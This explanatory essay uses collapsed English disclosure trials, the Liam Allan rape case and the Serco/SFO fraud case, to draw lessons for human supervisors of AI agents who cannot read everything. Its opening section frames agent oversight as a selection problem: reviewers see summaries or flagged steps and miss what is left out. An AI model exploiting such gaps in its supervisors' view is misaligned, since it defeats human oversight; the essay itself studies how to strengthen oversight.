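# Human oversight under information overload: lessons from collapsed disclosure trials for supervising AI agents

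## What criminal disclosure is and why volume strains it

Disclosure, in the criminal law of England and Wales, is the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that could undermine the prosecution case or assist the defence. Investigators gather far more than prosecutors present to a jury, including phone downloads, company email, CCTV footage, officers' notes and accounts from uncalled witnesses. Lawyers use the term "unused material" for relevant material that the prosecution does not rely on as evidence. The defence usually cannot search this material, so a fair trial depends on someone on the prosecution side finding what helps the defendant and handing it over. Several prosecutions collapsed because nobody did this in time, and official reviewers then reconstructed who had examined which material and who had checked their work.

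People who supervise AI agents are in a similar position to prosecutors. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, and it can leave a record longer than its supervisor has time to read. The supervisor therefore sees a selection from that record, perhaps a summary, a few flagged steps or a request to allow the next action. If the selection leaves out the step that mattered, the supervisor will miss it, however carefully they judge the rest. The comparison is loose in places. An agent may keep acting while its supervisor reviews the record, whereas seized documents don't change during review. A defence lawyer also has every reason to look for what the prosecution missed, and often nobody does the same for an agent's record.

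### The duty and the test

Until the 1990s, only judge-made law governed disclosure. In a series of cases, failure to disclose led to grave miscarriages of justice, according to *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), an independent review for the government by the barrister Jonathan Fisher. A Royal Commission followed, and then Parliament passed the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996*, which still sets the rules.

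Under section 3 of the Act, the prosecutor must disclose any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of helping the defendant's. If there is none, the prosecutor must say so in writing. This disclosure test has a low threshold. An item can meet it without proving innocence or even making it likely. After the first round of disclosure, the prosecutor must keep checking whether any undisclosed material now meets the test, until the verdict or until the prosecutor drops the case. A court can permit the prosecution to withhold an item in the public interest.

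The Act originally worded the initial duty more weakly, covering material that "in the prosecutor's opinion" might undermine the case. Amendments in force from April 2005 replaced the prosecutor's opinion with what someone could reasonably think of the material, and extended the initial duty to material that assists the defence. Twenty years later, Fisher still met officers who were unsure whether the test was objective or subjective.

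The prosecution side has to select which material to give the defence. Fisher considered handing over everything, which lawyers call giving the defence the keys to the warehouse, but rejected it because it would require a different philosophy of criminal justice, new data protection law and much more public money.

### One email, from seizure to the defence

Suppose investigators suspect a company of false accounting. A seized laptop contains an email telling the defendant, a finance manager, that the auditors had approved the disputed entries. The email helps the defence because it suggests that the manager acted honestly. Several people have to make the right decision before the defence receives it.

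The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020) divides the work on the police side into three functions. Investigators gather and keep material. The officer in charge directs the investigation. The disclosure officer examines what the police have kept, reveals it to the prosecutor and certifies that this has been done. One person may perform all three functions in a small case. The prosecutor is usually a lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which is separate from the police. But the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles the largest fraud and bribery cases, both investigates and prosecutes. Investigators outside the police must have regard to the Code.

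The first step is seizure, which is the investigator's decision. The Code directs investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. The CPS's *Disclosure Manual* says prosecutors should discuss the digital strategy with investigators early.

The investigator or disclosure officer then decides how to search the laptop, with the prosecutor's advice where they seek it. *A joint review of the disclosure process* (Metropolitan Police Service and CPS, 2018) explains that officers are not expected to examine every digital item individually, and that where the volume is large they may use samples, key words or other search tools. They should record the method and the words, and inform the prosecution and the defence. *Attorney General's guidelines on disclosure 2011* (Attorney General's Office, 2011) traces this permission to guidelines of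 April 2005, which let disclosure officers meet their duty to inspect digital material by using search terms or "dip sampling", which means opening some of the items and leaving the rest.

A search term is a word or pattern that selects which documents a person will read. A search for "auditor" will miss an email that reads "the accountants are happy with the March figures". Nobody has assessed that email, and nobody on the prosecution side knows it exists.

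If the search selects the email, the investigator, the officer in charge or the disclosure officer must decide whether it is relevant. Under the Code's broad definition, material is relevant if it appears to have some bearing on the offence, on a person under investigation or on the surrounding circumstances, unless it could have no impact on the case. Much dull material meets this test. But if the police wrongly judge an item irrelevant, it does not go on the schedule, and the prosecutor has no entry to question.

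The disclosure officer writes the schedule, a list describing the unused material, from which prosecutors and the defence learn what exists. Each description should be detailed enough for the prosecutor to decide whether to inspect the item. The entry "email, 4 March" is too vague for that, whereas "email to defendant stating that auditors approved the March entries" would lead almost any prosecutor to ask for a copy.

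Where separate entries would be disproportionate, the disclosure officer may use block listing, which records many similar items as one entry with a quantity and a general title, such as "11,400 emails from the finance department". Any item in the block that might meet the disclosure test must still have its own entry, and the officer can only identify those items by reading them or finding them by search. Block listing therefore reduces the work of describing documents, but the officer still needs to know what is in them.

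The disclosure officer must also draw the prosecutor's attention to anything that may meet the test, and supply a copy. Both officials presume that items in some categories, including crime reports, incident logs and earlier accounts by witnesses, probably meet the test, and the prosecutor receives copies of these whatever the disclosure officer thinks. An ordinary business email will usually fall outside those categories. The prosecutor will see it if the disclosure officer flags it, or if the prosecutor reads the schedule and asks for it.

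Under the Code, the prosecutor then marks whether each item on the schedule meets the disclosure test and records a reason for every item that does. For much of the material, the prosecutor decides from the disclosure officer's description alone.

Quality assurance is the weakest part of the process. The disclosure officer signs a certificate that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the prosecutor has seen everything relevant, in effect vouching for their own work. The prosecutor provides the outside check and, according to the Metropolitan Police Service and CPS, must be alert to material the police have not revealed and probe when something seems to be missing. But the Code does not require a second person to recheck a sample of the reviewer's decisions. Agencies that run large cases set up their own checks. HMCPSI's *Serious Fraud Office* (2024), a report by the inspectorate of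 prosecution services, found that in one failed SFO case the information for those checks came mainly from the case team, so managers could not easily challenge it. The SFO has since brought in scrutiny from outside the case team.

The defence then receives the items that meet the test, together with the schedule of non-sensitive material. The prosecution keeps a second schedule, which lists items whose disclosure could seriously harm an important public interest. In the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, the defendant must respond with a defence statement setting out the nature of the defence and the facts in dispute. The disclosure officer must then go back through the retained material with that statement in mind. An email that looked routine in the first review can become important once the manager has explained that he relied on the auditors.

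The defence can also ask a judge to order disclosure under section 8 of the 1996 Act, but only if it has given a defence statement and has reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution holds something it should have disclosed. The finance manager may remember the email and ask for it. A defendant who never saw the helpful document has little to go on except the schedule. If the schedule omits the document, or lists it only within a block of 11,400 items, the defendant may not know to ask for it.

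### The arithmetic of volume

The 1996 Act dates from a time of paper files and dial-up modems. According to Fisher, the largest case on the SFO's system now holds 48 million documents, or 6.5 terabytes of data. At an assumed one minute per document, reading them all once would take 800,000 hours, or ten years for a team of fifty people each working 1,600 hours a year. The Home Office's July 2026 announcement, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, cites an estimate that police officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files for cases that went no further, which is about two-thirds of those 800,000 hours.

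That case is extreme, but much smaller ones are also too large to read in full. According to the same announcement, the average fraud case has more than 4 million documents. Reading them at a minute each would take about 42 person-years. The Metropolitan Police Service and CPS note that a single phone can yield hundreds of thousands of pages. At a minute per page, 200,000 pages would occupy one officer for two years, and few police investigations could spare an officer for that long.

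Even with searches, disclosure takes a quarter of the SFO's operational budget and 40 per cent of its staff capacity, according to the SFO's own rough estimate, reported by HMCPSI.

Search terms make the numbers manageable, but they miss some of the documents that matter. If a set of terms selects 2 per cent of the 48 million documents, 960,000 remain, and the reading falls from 500 person-years to ten. The number missed depends on the search's recall, which is the share of the documents that matter that it finds. Suppose that 1,000 of the documents meet the disclosure test and the search has a recall of 80 per cent. The search then misses 200 of them, which stay among the 47 million documents that no one will open, and the results don't show how many were missed. HMCPSI warn that search systems built for millions of files "will never return all results". They describe a common belief that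 search terms are infallible, which they trace to people's experience of searching a single Word document, where search works differently.

Sampling has a different weakness, in that it is a poor way to find a single email. If 100 documents in a collection of one million meet the test, a reviewer who opens 1,000 at random has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing any of them. But a sample can show fairly well what a collection mostly consists of, which helps in deciding whether to search it further or list it as a block.

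Ministers have sometimes described the present rules as stricter than they are. In the July 2026 announcement, they said that officers manually process and summarise every file that could be relevant, but the Code already permits block listing and the guidelines have long permitted searches. However, the Code does not state plainly that officers may leave some items unread. *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the Home Office's formal response to Fisher's recommendations, commits the government to amending the Code to make this explicit.

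### Four ways to lose the email

By the time of the trial, a helpful email that never reached the defence could have gone astray at any of four points.

1. It was never selected. The search terms did not match it, the sample did not include it, or nobody searched the device at all.
2. A search or a person selected it, but nobody read it. It sat in a queue until the time ran out, or a reviewer marked a whole batch as done after opening part of it.
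3. Someone read it and misjudged it, perhaps as irrelevant, perhaps as relevant but no help to the defence.
4. Someone judged it correctly and did not pass it on. The reviewer's note never reached the disclosure officer, or the disclosure officer never told the prosecutor, or the prosecutor never sent the copy.

Volume bears most directly on the first two failures. Reviewers can read a single box of papers without search terms, and they can usually get through forty documents in the time available. The third failure can happen with a ten-page file if the reader does not know what the defence will be or misunderstands the test, though a reader on the nine-hundredth email of the week is presumably more prone to it. The fourth, a failure of communication between people, can happen at any volume, and a large case makes it more likely mainly because more people are involved.

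The remedies differ too. Extra reviewers shorten the queue but do not find documents that the search missed. A quality assurance sample of reviewers' decisions can catch misjudged documents, provided that it includes some they rejected. It cannot catch documents the search did not select, because reviewers made no decision about them. Someone has to look for those among the unselected documents.

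All four look the same to the defence, because in each case the email is absent. Anyone trying to tell them apart afterwards needs a record of the search and the reading. Under CPS guidance on digital evidence, the record of a search should contain the keywords, the steps the investigators took and their reasons for taking them.

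## The Allan case of 2017, where one phone was searched and no record was kept

In late 2017 the prosecution of Liam Allan, a student accused of rape and sexual assault, collapsed at Croydon Crown Court because of messages on the complainant's phone. The police had held a copy of the messages for about 21 months, and the one officer who searched it had not recorded how he did so. There was far less material than in a fraud case, and few people handled it, so it is fairly easy to follow who knew what. Most of the detail comes from the joint review that the Metropolitan Police Service and CPS published in January 2018.

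### From the phone to the trial

The complainant went to the police in January 2016. Allan told them in interview that the relationship was consensual, and his solicitor later said that Allan had told police about the messages when they arrested him, according to the BBC's *Met Police to conduct urgent review after rape trial collapse*. The officer in the case, who ran the investigation day to day, sent the complainant's phone to the police forensic laboratory to recover deleted messages. The download contained over 57,000 lines of message data. The officer searched it, and in February 2016 noted on the crime report that it had produced no relevant data.

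That September a police inspector sent the case to the CPS for a decision on charges, with the crime report attached. The prosecutor asked for more information, none of it about phones, and authorised charges in February 2017.

The schedule of unused material reached the CPS on 3 March 2017 with three entries, none for the download. By then a second prosecutor had taken over. This prosecutor had both the schedule and the crime report, which mentioned the download, but did not query the discrepancy. Their only entry in the disclosure record, dated 23 May, stated that they had reviewed the unused material and that it contained nothing undermining to disclose.

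In June the defence statement asked for all text messages between Allan and the complainant, and for her social media messages about the relationship. The officer replied that there were a few Snapchat messages and that a wider check of social media was not "proportionate or necessary". The prosecutor relayed this to the defence, saying the officer had not made wider checks because he had not identified the material as supportive or undermining. This reasoning was circular, because he could not identify material as either without checking it.

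Nobody on the prosecution side looked closely at disclosure until a telephone conference on 26 October, a month before the trial. A week later the prosecution's barrister asked whether the full download was available and whether anyone had looked at it. The officer replied that there was nothing relevant on it, and they agreed that the defence did not need a copy. The CPS had already served some messages between the complainant and a friend as part of its own case, which seems to contradict the note that the phone held no relevant data.

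The barrister then had to drop out, and Jerry Hayes took over shortly before the trial opened on 27 November. Defence counsel asked again for the download, and the officer gave Hayes the same assurance. Hayes intended to look at it overnight but could not. The next day, when the complainant gave evidence, Hayes handed a copy to the defence. Defence counsel worked through it overnight on 29 November and found messages that seriously undermined the allegation. The judge discharged the jury on 30 November, and the prosecution dropped the case on 14 December.

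### How much there was to read

Journalists reported a smaller number at first. Police Professional's *MPS to conduct urgent review after rape trial halted*, like most coverage that December, describes a disk of 40,000 messages. The figure of 57,000 comes from the later joint review and counts lines, though some newspapers reported it as messages. The two figures may not conflict, because a long message can run over several lines. Allan gave Calum McCrae a third figure in *It's a question of who is more believable in court. That's scary*. He recalled 2,418 pages with about 30 messages on each, which would make more than 72,000, and said the court had heard there were 2,000. Somebody may have mistaken pages for messages. The calculations below use 57,000 lines because that is the official figure and reading time depends on the number of lines.

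At an assumed five seconds a line, reading the whole download would take about 79 hours, or two working weeks. Defence counsel had less time than that, and Allan remembered her reading until four in the morning. Two ten-hour nights at that rate would have covered only a quarter of the download, so she must have skimmed or gone straight to the parts most likely to matter. It helped that she knew what the defence was and that Allan was reading too.

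But the police could have had much the same help. If his solicitor's account is right, Allan had pointed them to the messages at the start, and five months before the trial the defence statement named the relevant conversations. In *The "near miss" of Liam Allan*, the legal academic Tom Smith therefore argues that the quantity of phone data "lacks weight" as an explanation for the failure. Judges had recommended years earlier that the two sides agree on search terms when there was too much to read, and Allan was willing to help. Smith's argument seems right about this phone, although it doesn't settle whether the officer had time to accept that help.

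### Four people relied on a search they had not seen

Four people let the case go forward without opening the download: the inspector who referred it, the prosecutor who authorised the charges, the prosecutor who took over, and the first prosecution barrister. The inspector relied on the officer's statement that the phone held nothing relevant. The charging prosecutor never asked about it. The second prosecutor and the barrister took the officer's word. The joint reviewers thought the second prosecutor should not have left the questions to the barrister.

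*Met Police detective in collapsed rape cases removed from investigations* (Dearden, 2017) reported that when the case collapsed, the Met stressed that no investigation is the work of one officer alone and that line managers supervise them all. That is a lot of checking on paper, but the only opinion anyone had of the phone download was one officer's.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an officer's assurance is wrong in one case in ten, and four people each look at some of the material themselves, with an even chance of spotting the mistake. If their chances are independent, all four will miss it one time in sixteen, so a mistake gets through in one case in 160. If the four instead ask the officer and accept the answer, a mistake gets through in one case in ten, as if nobody had checked. Adding more people who ask the same officer makes no difference.

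Repetition may even make things worse, because each repeat looks like a new opinion. The prosecutor had never viewed the download, so the entry of 23 May can have covered little more than the three items on the schedule. Yet anyone reading it would think a lawyer had gone through the unused material and found nothing.

Someone could have made an independent check without 79 hours of reading. Comparing the crime report with the schedule would have taken a few minutes and shown that a phone download was missing from the schedule. Asking the officer which words he had searched for would have shown that he had no record of them. Any of the four could also have opened the download and looked at the messages between the two people in the case.

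Nobody did these things, partly because prosecutors in general had stopped expecting good schedules. The police and CPS inspectorates, HMIC and HMCPSI, had examined 146 Crown Court files for *Making it fair* (2017), published four months before the trial. They found that police schedules were routinely poor and that prosecutors failed to challenge them. In the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the inspector of constabulary, Wendy Williams, told MPs that only 18.9 per cent of cases had a main schedule of the correct quality. Kevin McGinty, the chief inspector of the CPS, described a "culture of defeat" among prosecutors, who felt that the system would grind to a halt if they challenged every bad schedule. He thought they were probably right. A three-item schedule with something missing was therefore not unusual.

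Hayes received the same assurance as the others and did not read the download either. But unlike them, he gave it to someone who had a strong reason to search it properly. The outcome of the trial depended on this decision, which he made on the second day.

### The officer's memory of having read it

On 4 December, four days after the judge discharged the jury, the officer explained in an email why he had told the CPS and the first barrister that he had looked through the download and identified everything relevant. He attributed the mistake to the number of phone downloads he dealt with, and wrote, "I had wrongly assured myself that I had looked through this entire download".

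If that is true, he believed what he told the lawyers in November 2017 and was not lying. He had searched the phone about 21 months earlier and had handled other phones since. After a year or two, searching a download and opening some of the results probably feels much like having read it. His note on the crime report would have supported the false memory, because it recorded his conclusion but not his method. If he had also noted the method, for example "searched for the suspect's name, read 300 lines", he would have seen at once that he had not read the other 56,700.

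The email is still a weak source because he wrote it after the collapse, when he had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, and nobody can check it without a record of the search. Other accounts differ. Hayes told the court that the officer appeared not to have reviewed the disk at all, while the BBC understood that police had looked at thousands of messages. According to McCrae, the officer had told Hayes that the material was very personal and clearly not disclosable, which suggests he had read at least some of it.

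So it is unknown whether the officer's search missed the messages, he left them unread, or he read them and misjudged them. Tom Smith adds that police may have realised the mistake after charging Allan and not wanted to reveal it, a possibility not ruled out by the officer's email. The joint reviewers found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld the download.

### One phone or twenty cases

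One officer working only on this case could have read all 57,000 lines in two weeks, and the police had the phone for about eight months before they first sent the case to the CPS. The phone was not especially full. A former counter-terrorism detective told the Law Gazette about phones with hundreds of thousands of lines of messages.

But the officer had over 20 cases, according to the BBC's *Met Police apologise for Liam Allan rape case errors*, and the Met acknowledged that this was too many. If each of 20 cases had involved one phone of this size, reading them all would have taken about 1,580 hours, roughly a full working year with no time for interviews, court or other work. The detective who spoke to the Law Gazette added that a trainee in an ordinary police unit would have limited knowledge of how to search such data, whereas a counter-terrorism unit had full-time examiners and a large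 software budget. An overloaded detective with poor search skills has little choice but to read a sample and risk missing relevant evidence.

The two officials who presented the joint review disagreed in public about the role of workload. Claire Lindley, the chief crown prosecutor for south London, said "This is not about resources", and blamed the officer's mistake and the prosecutor's failure to challenge it, according to The Independent's article *Liam Allan*. Commander Richard Smith of the Met said the officer felt that his number of cases had contributed. A 2015 review of rape investigations in London had already raised concern about excessive workloads among police and prosecutors, according to the BBC's *Metropolitan Police review of rape cases evidence*.

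On this evidence, the overload came from the officer's caseload rather than from the phone. His caseload explains the incomplete search and the confused memory of it reasonably well. It is a weaker explanation for the missing note of his method and the missing schedule entry, which would have taken him a minute or two to write. Tired, busy people do skip small tasks too, so caseload may have contributed to those omissions. It cannot explain the failures of the inspector and the lawyers unless they were also overloaded, and the joint reviewers give no figures for their workloads.

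A second rape prosecution involving the same officer collapsed within a week of Allan's acquittal. Police appear to have followed the procedures in that case, according to the BBC, although they could perhaps have acted faster. The trouble may therefore not have been simply one careless detective.

### The official finding and Allan's objection

The joint reviewers attributed the failure to "a combination of error, lack of challenge, and lack of knowledge". The error was mainly the officer's, in his search and in the schedule, and the prosecutors failed to challenge it. The reviewers did not say whose knowledge was lacking, but they recommended disclosure training for all police officers, which suggests they meant knowledge of the rules. The officer asked to move to other duties, and the Met did not discipline him because it found no evidence of misconduct.

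Allan welcomed the recommendations but said, "The report fails to address the true failures of this case." In the Guernsey Press article *Former rape suspect Liam Allan says every day was a battle* (2018), he said that the evidence looked "cherry picked" because the prosecution had used only messages that helped its own side. A few months later he told McCrae that police had either not bothered to read the download properly or had read it and hidden what helped him.

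He has a point about the review, because the two organisations that made the mistakes wrote it, and its seven pages established almost nothing about how the officer had searched. The review's finding of no evidence of deliberate withholding means less because there was no record of the search, which would have been the best evidence either way. But the one-sided selection does not show concealment. An officer who searched only for material to support the charge would have produced the same selection without hiding anything, though he would still have breached his duty to follow lines of inquiry pointing away from the suspect.

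The Met then put 120 officers to work full time on checking disclosure in 600 live rape and sexual offence cases, according to the CPS's *Metropolitan Police Service and Crown Prosecution publish review into R v Allan* (2018), and national reforms followed. A wider CPS review covered 3,600 sex cases. The Law Gazette reported that prosecutors stopped 47 of them, five primarily because of disclosure. The reasons for stopping the other 42 included investigators examining texts, emails and social media too late.

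## The Serco case of 2021, where reviewers read the document and it was still not disclosed

In the Allan case, it is unclear whether anyone on the prosecution side read the messages that mattered. In the Serco case, three barristers working for the SFO opened the document that later led to the trial's collapse, and all three marked it as relevant. The SFO listed it on the schedule of unused material, apparently three times, but the defence did not receive it until the trial was under way.

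### A trial that ended in its fourth week

Serco is an outsourcing company that ran the electronic tagging of offenders for the Ministry of Justice. The SFO began investigating in 2013 and alleged that Serco had hidden from the ministry how much profit the contract made. In July 2019 a subsidiary, Serco Geografix, entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a prosecution as long as the company meets conditions such as paying a penalty. Under the agreement, it took responsibility for three offences of fraud and two of false accounting. The SFO also charged two former managers with fraud (SFO, 2021). Nicholas Woods, finance director of Serco's Home Affairs division, faced one count, and Simon Marshall, operations director of field services, faced three.

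The defence did not dispute that payments between Serco companies had lowered the profit reported on the contract. According to DLA Piper (2021), defence lawyers argued that this was a legitimate and common accounting method and that Serco's senior managers had approved it. A board minute showing that those managers knew about the method would therefore easily meet the disclosure test, even though it would not prove that Woods and Marshall were honest, since their superiors might have been dishonest too.

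The trial opened at Southwark Crown Court at the end of March 2021 and was due to last nine weeks. The disclosure problem emerged on 13 April. The SFO said in its statement that a prosecution review had uncovered the errors, but Brian Altman, the barrister who later investigated the collapse, told MPs that the defence had noticed a board minute was missing. Both accounts can be true if the defence's discovery prompted the review. The SFO then found that it had withheld other documents too.

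The SFO asked the judge, Mrs Justice Tipples, to adjourn the case so that it could correct its disclosure and hold a retrial. Its director, Lisa Osofsky, later said that this would have taken three months. The judge refused on 26 April because, according to the Law Gazette, the defendants had already faced the charges for too long and an adjournment was not in the public interest. *Serious Fraud Office (SFO) Disclosure Failings Cause Serco Fraud Trial Collapse* (Borwick, 2021) reports that she found the disclosure process so undermined that the trial could not go on safely and fairly. The SFO offered no evidence, and she directed the jury to acquit both men.

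Regulation Tomorrow's *The trial of SFO's case against former Serco executives collapses* (2021) reports that the judge also expressed "real concerns in relation to the nature of the prosecution". Better disclosure might not have led to convictions, then, although Osofsky still thought the SFO had a good case. She told MPs that the SFO had paid £2.7 million in costs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Excess votes 2020-21* (2022). The payment pushed the SFO so far over budget that it had to ask Parliament for another £2.55 million.

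### Two tags on a panel

The SFO commissioned Altman to find out what had gone wrong. He published his report in July 2022. Most of what follows comes from his answers to questions about it that October, in the Justice Committee's *The work of the Serious Fraud Office* (2022).

The missing document was a minute from a board in the Home Affairs division, where Woods had been finance director. Reviewers read documents in the SFO's review software and recorded their decisions by setting tags on a panel. One tag marked a document as relevant, and another marked it as potentially disclosable, meaning it might meet the disclosure test.

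Two of the reviewers tagged the minute as relevant but did not set the other tag. They told Altman that they had not thought setting it was part of their role. Altman was not sure whether this was right, but said that if it was, the training, guidance and communication "had completely failed".

The least experienced reviewer correctly set both tags, but in April or May 2020 she came back to the minute and removed the tag for potential disclosure. Altman called this "simply inexplicable".

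If the two reviewers' account is right, they knew the disclosure test but thought that someone else would apply it, so they did not misjudge the minute. Altman concluded in his report that the reviewers' failures had nothing to do with their ability, or with their understanding of the software, relevance or the disclosure test.

An unset tag is a poor way to record a decision, because it could mean either that the reviewer decided the document could not help the defence or that the reviewer never considered the question. A colleague looking at the panel afterwards cannot tell which. If the software had required a yes or a no, the two reviewers would have had to decide or ask whose decision it was.

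Like the officer in the Allan case, the reviewers gave their explanation after the trial collapsed, and a misunderstanding is less embarrassing than a misjudgement. Their explanation could be tested by checking how they tagged other documents. If they thought disclosure was someone else's task, they would have left that tag unset on almost all of them. If they had used it elsewhere, that would suggest they misjudged this document. Their less experienced colleague did use the tag, so at least one reviewer understood the task differently, and the instructions were probably unclear.

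*The SFO on trial; can it change its ways?* (Vamos, Duggin and Hyde, 2022) reports that Altman referred to the SFO's "embarrassment of internal disclosure guidance documents" and questioned how much they helped reviewers. Vamos, Duggin and Hyde work at Peters & Peters, the firm that defended Marshall, so they had an interest in the outcome, but other lawyers' summaries of Altman's report are similar. *Distrust, bias and incompetence at the SFO* (de Jersey and Davies, 2022) describes reviewers who were overloaded with detail and lost sight of the real issues in the case.

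One of Altman's proposals was for reviewers to certify that they had read and understood the guidance. This would at least record who had received which version. But it seems unlikely to have prevented this mistake, because people who misunderstand their instructions usually believe they have understood them, and would sign.

### The entries on the schedule

Because all three reviewers had tagged the minute as relevant, it went on the schedule, a spreadsheet dated 31 July 2020. Altman thought it appeared in three places because there were different versions of it. The defence therefore had three chances to spot the minute and ask for it in the eight months before the trial.

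The defence did not ask for the document because the descriptions, written manually by reviewers or other staff, did not show clearly enough what it was. Vamos and colleagues list inadequate manual descriptions among the causes Altman identified for the collapse.

The schedule was also the SFO's own best chance of catching the reviewers' mistake. A prosecutor who read the list of relevant documents that nobody had marked for disclosure would have wondered why board minutes were on it, but only if the entry described them as board minutes. The vague descriptions therefore weakened the prosecution's check as well as the defence's. Listing the minute three times didn't help much, since a reader who could not recognise it from one vague entry was unlikely to recognise it from two more.

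Unlike the schedule in the Allan case, this one did not leave the crucial item out, so its weakness was harder to see.

### A disclosure officer learning on the job

The disclosure officer was an experienced SFO employee but had never done the job before he took it on in October 2017, four years into the investigation. The case controller told Altman that former disclosure officers were reluctant to do the job again, and that the SFO had to appoint from whoever was available. This officer was to learn the role on the job, with training and support. Altman called that approach wrong-headed for a case of this size. In his report, quoted in the Law Gazette, he wrote that the officer's "inexperience should have disqualified him".

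The officer complained that colleagues had marginalised and undermined him. Altman reached no conclusion on the individual complaints but thought that, if they were accurate, the officer had lacked authority. That could matter for the tags, because the reviewers were barristers. Even if the officer had noticed that they were leaving out half of their task, a newcomer whom colleagues did not take seriously would have found it hard to tell them.

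The job was still unpopular in 2024, when HMCPSI found that many SFO staff did not see it as a route to promotion and that criticism of disclosure officers in recent reviews had put people off further. Reviews like Altman's may have made it harder to recruit the experienced officers he wanted.

The SFO brought in an experienced deputy disclosure officer around October 2019 because disclosure was already in trouble, but he left in March 2020. In emails that January and again when he left, he gave instructions for continuing the work and its quality assurance. He also met the case controller and his own line manager, and warned them that the case would go backwards if they did not deal with the problem of the disclosure officer.

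The case controller took the warning seriously and brought in a lawyer to fill the gap, but the lawyer lacked the skills. A very experienced barrister who had worked on disclosure had also left. Altman also said that a departing team member's very detailed handover note "just did not work".

According to Vamos and colleagues, nobody carried out a quality assurance review after 2019. Nobody was therefore checking the reviewers' decisions when the deputy left in March 2020, when the least experienced reviewer removed her correct tag in April or May, or when the schedule followed in July. It is less clear whether earlier checks could have caught the other two reviewers' omissions, because Altman did not tell MPs when those two had tagged the minute.

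As in the Allan case, there was plenty of formal supervision. Osofsky told the Public Accounts Committee that every case has a case controller, and above them a head of division who does quality assurance along the way. Her colleague Michelle Crotty, the SFO's chief capability officer, was franker. She told the Justice Committee that there had been a lot of trust, and that managers had sometimes accepted assurances that everything was fine without looking for evidence.

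### Performance forms with false dates

The SFO was also supposed to monitor the performance of the barristers it hired, through meetings and written forms. By 2019 this had lapsed. Sara Lawson, who became the SFO's general counsel that May, insisted that case teams complete the forms. On the Serco case, the disclosure officer ended up doing this. So many forms were overdue that he created some and backdated them. Altman found empty boxes and entries repeated across forms. He also learned that backdating was widespread.

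The committee's chair suggested that a backdated form was deliberately misleading. Altman had avoided saying so in his report because it was close to the limit of his remit, but he called backdating "naughty, to say the least" and said the forms had no value. He asked what notes anyone could have relied on to describe how a barrister had performed on a date long past.

The forms were arguably worse than useless. If a file contains no performance reviews for three years, anyone who opens it can see that nobody has been monitoring the reviewer. Once somebody fills in the missing forms, the file looks normal. Lawson had good reason to insist on the forms, but she could easily check only whether a team had returned them, and a team could return them without having monitored anyone.

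Altman said he did not know whether filling in the forms honestly would have prevented the trial's collapse, and there is some reason to doubt it. According to the SFO's *Implementation Update* (2022), he recommended adding the amount and accuracy of each reviewer's work to the form, which suggests that the old form did not cover them properly. A manager could have filled it in truthfully and on time without looking at a reviewer's tags. In this case, the manager would also have been a first-time disclosure officer judging the work of barristers.

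### What a random check would have caught

According to de Jersey and Davies, Altman described the lack of quality assurance as "a serious systemic failure" and thought that continuing checks would have found the most important documents as the arguments in the case developed. How likely that is depends on how the SFO chose what to check.

In a hypothetical case, reviewers misjudge three copies of one document, and a second person rechecks a random 10 per cent of all decisions. Each copy has a 90 per cent chance of not being rechecked, so the chance that none of the three is rechecked is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. If the second person always recognises a mistake, this is also the chance that all three mistakes are missed. If they recognise a mistake only half the time, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

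A quality assurance sample is much better at finding a repeated error. Suppose a reviewer misunderstands the task and so mishandles 30 documents. The chance that a 10 per cent sample includes none of them is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. The table shows both chances for samples of different sizes. Its last column gives the time needed to recheck that share of the 1.9 million documents Osofsky reported for this case, assuming one minute per document.

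| Share of decisions rechecked | Chance of missing all 3 copies | Chance of missing all 30 documents | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 21% | 1,600 hours |
| 10% | 73% | 4% | 3,200 hours |
| 25% | 42% | 0.02% | 7,900 hours |
| 50% | 13% | almost nil | 15,800 hours |

Both kinds of mistake seem to have happened in the Serco case. If two reviewers really believed that the second tag was not their concern, they would have left it unset on many documents, and even a small sample would probably have exposed this. The SFO could then have had them recheck everything they had tagged as relevant, including the minute. Counting how often each reviewer had used the tag might have exposed the problem without anyone rereading a document, because some would have used it regularly and others hardly ever.

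The removed tag looks more like a single event, and a random sample would most likely have missed it. A better safeguard would be to have a second person check every document that a reviewer changes from disclosable to not disclosable. If there were 500 such changes and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 42 hours. The SFO could also have compared the tags on different versions of the same document and investigated any that differed, although software that only recognises exact copies would not have matched the versions.

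### The solicitors' letter of 2016

Marshall's solicitors, Peters & Peters, maintained that they had been pointing to board papers for years. On 9 November 2016, more than four years before the trial, they wrote to the SFO that they had no doubt it would have seen "all material prepared for and after Board Meetings" of three groups within Serco, including the Home Affairs Group. They added that Marshall could not think of any particular document the SFO was unlikely to have already.

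Osofsky gave a different impression when she spoke to the Public Accounts Committee in February 2022. She said the SFO's understanding of the defence had evolved over time, and there "came a point" when the defence asked for a document that the SFO then realised it had not handed over. The solicitors called this false, saying they had repeatedly stressed the importance of the board meetings and had asked early for disclosure. Laura Farris, an MP on the Justice Committee, asked Altman whether the SFO had in effect been blocking them.

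Altman rejected this as over-simplistic. In his view, the 2016 letter showed the defence's interest in divisional board papers but did not directly request their disclosure. He found that the failure was inadvertent. The case controller admitted to Altman that he had concentrated on the board minutes of the main company, Serco Ltd, and had not thought the divisional boards were central to disclosure.

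Altman seems to have read the letter correctly, since the solicitors did not ask for anything in the passage he read out. But the prosecution's duty to disclose does not depend on a request. The letter was useful because it showed the SFO where to look. De Jersey and Davies quote Altman's own finding that the defence teams had "clearly engaged with the SFO" to get material disclosed as early as possible.

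The tags and the schedule support his view that nobody hid the minute on purpose. A person who wanted to conceal it would hardly have marked it as relevant or listed it three times. Only the removal of the tag is unexplained. The case controller's focus on Serco Ltd was a judgement about what mattered rather than a slip, and he kept to it after the defence had named the divisional boards.

Following up the letter would have taken little time. If the Home Affairs board met once a month from 2010 to 2013, the period covered by the agreement with Serco Geografix, there would be 48 sets of minutes. One person could have read them all in 12 hours, assuming 15 minutes each. A 10 per cent random sample would have taken more than 250 times as long and would probably still have missed the relevant document.

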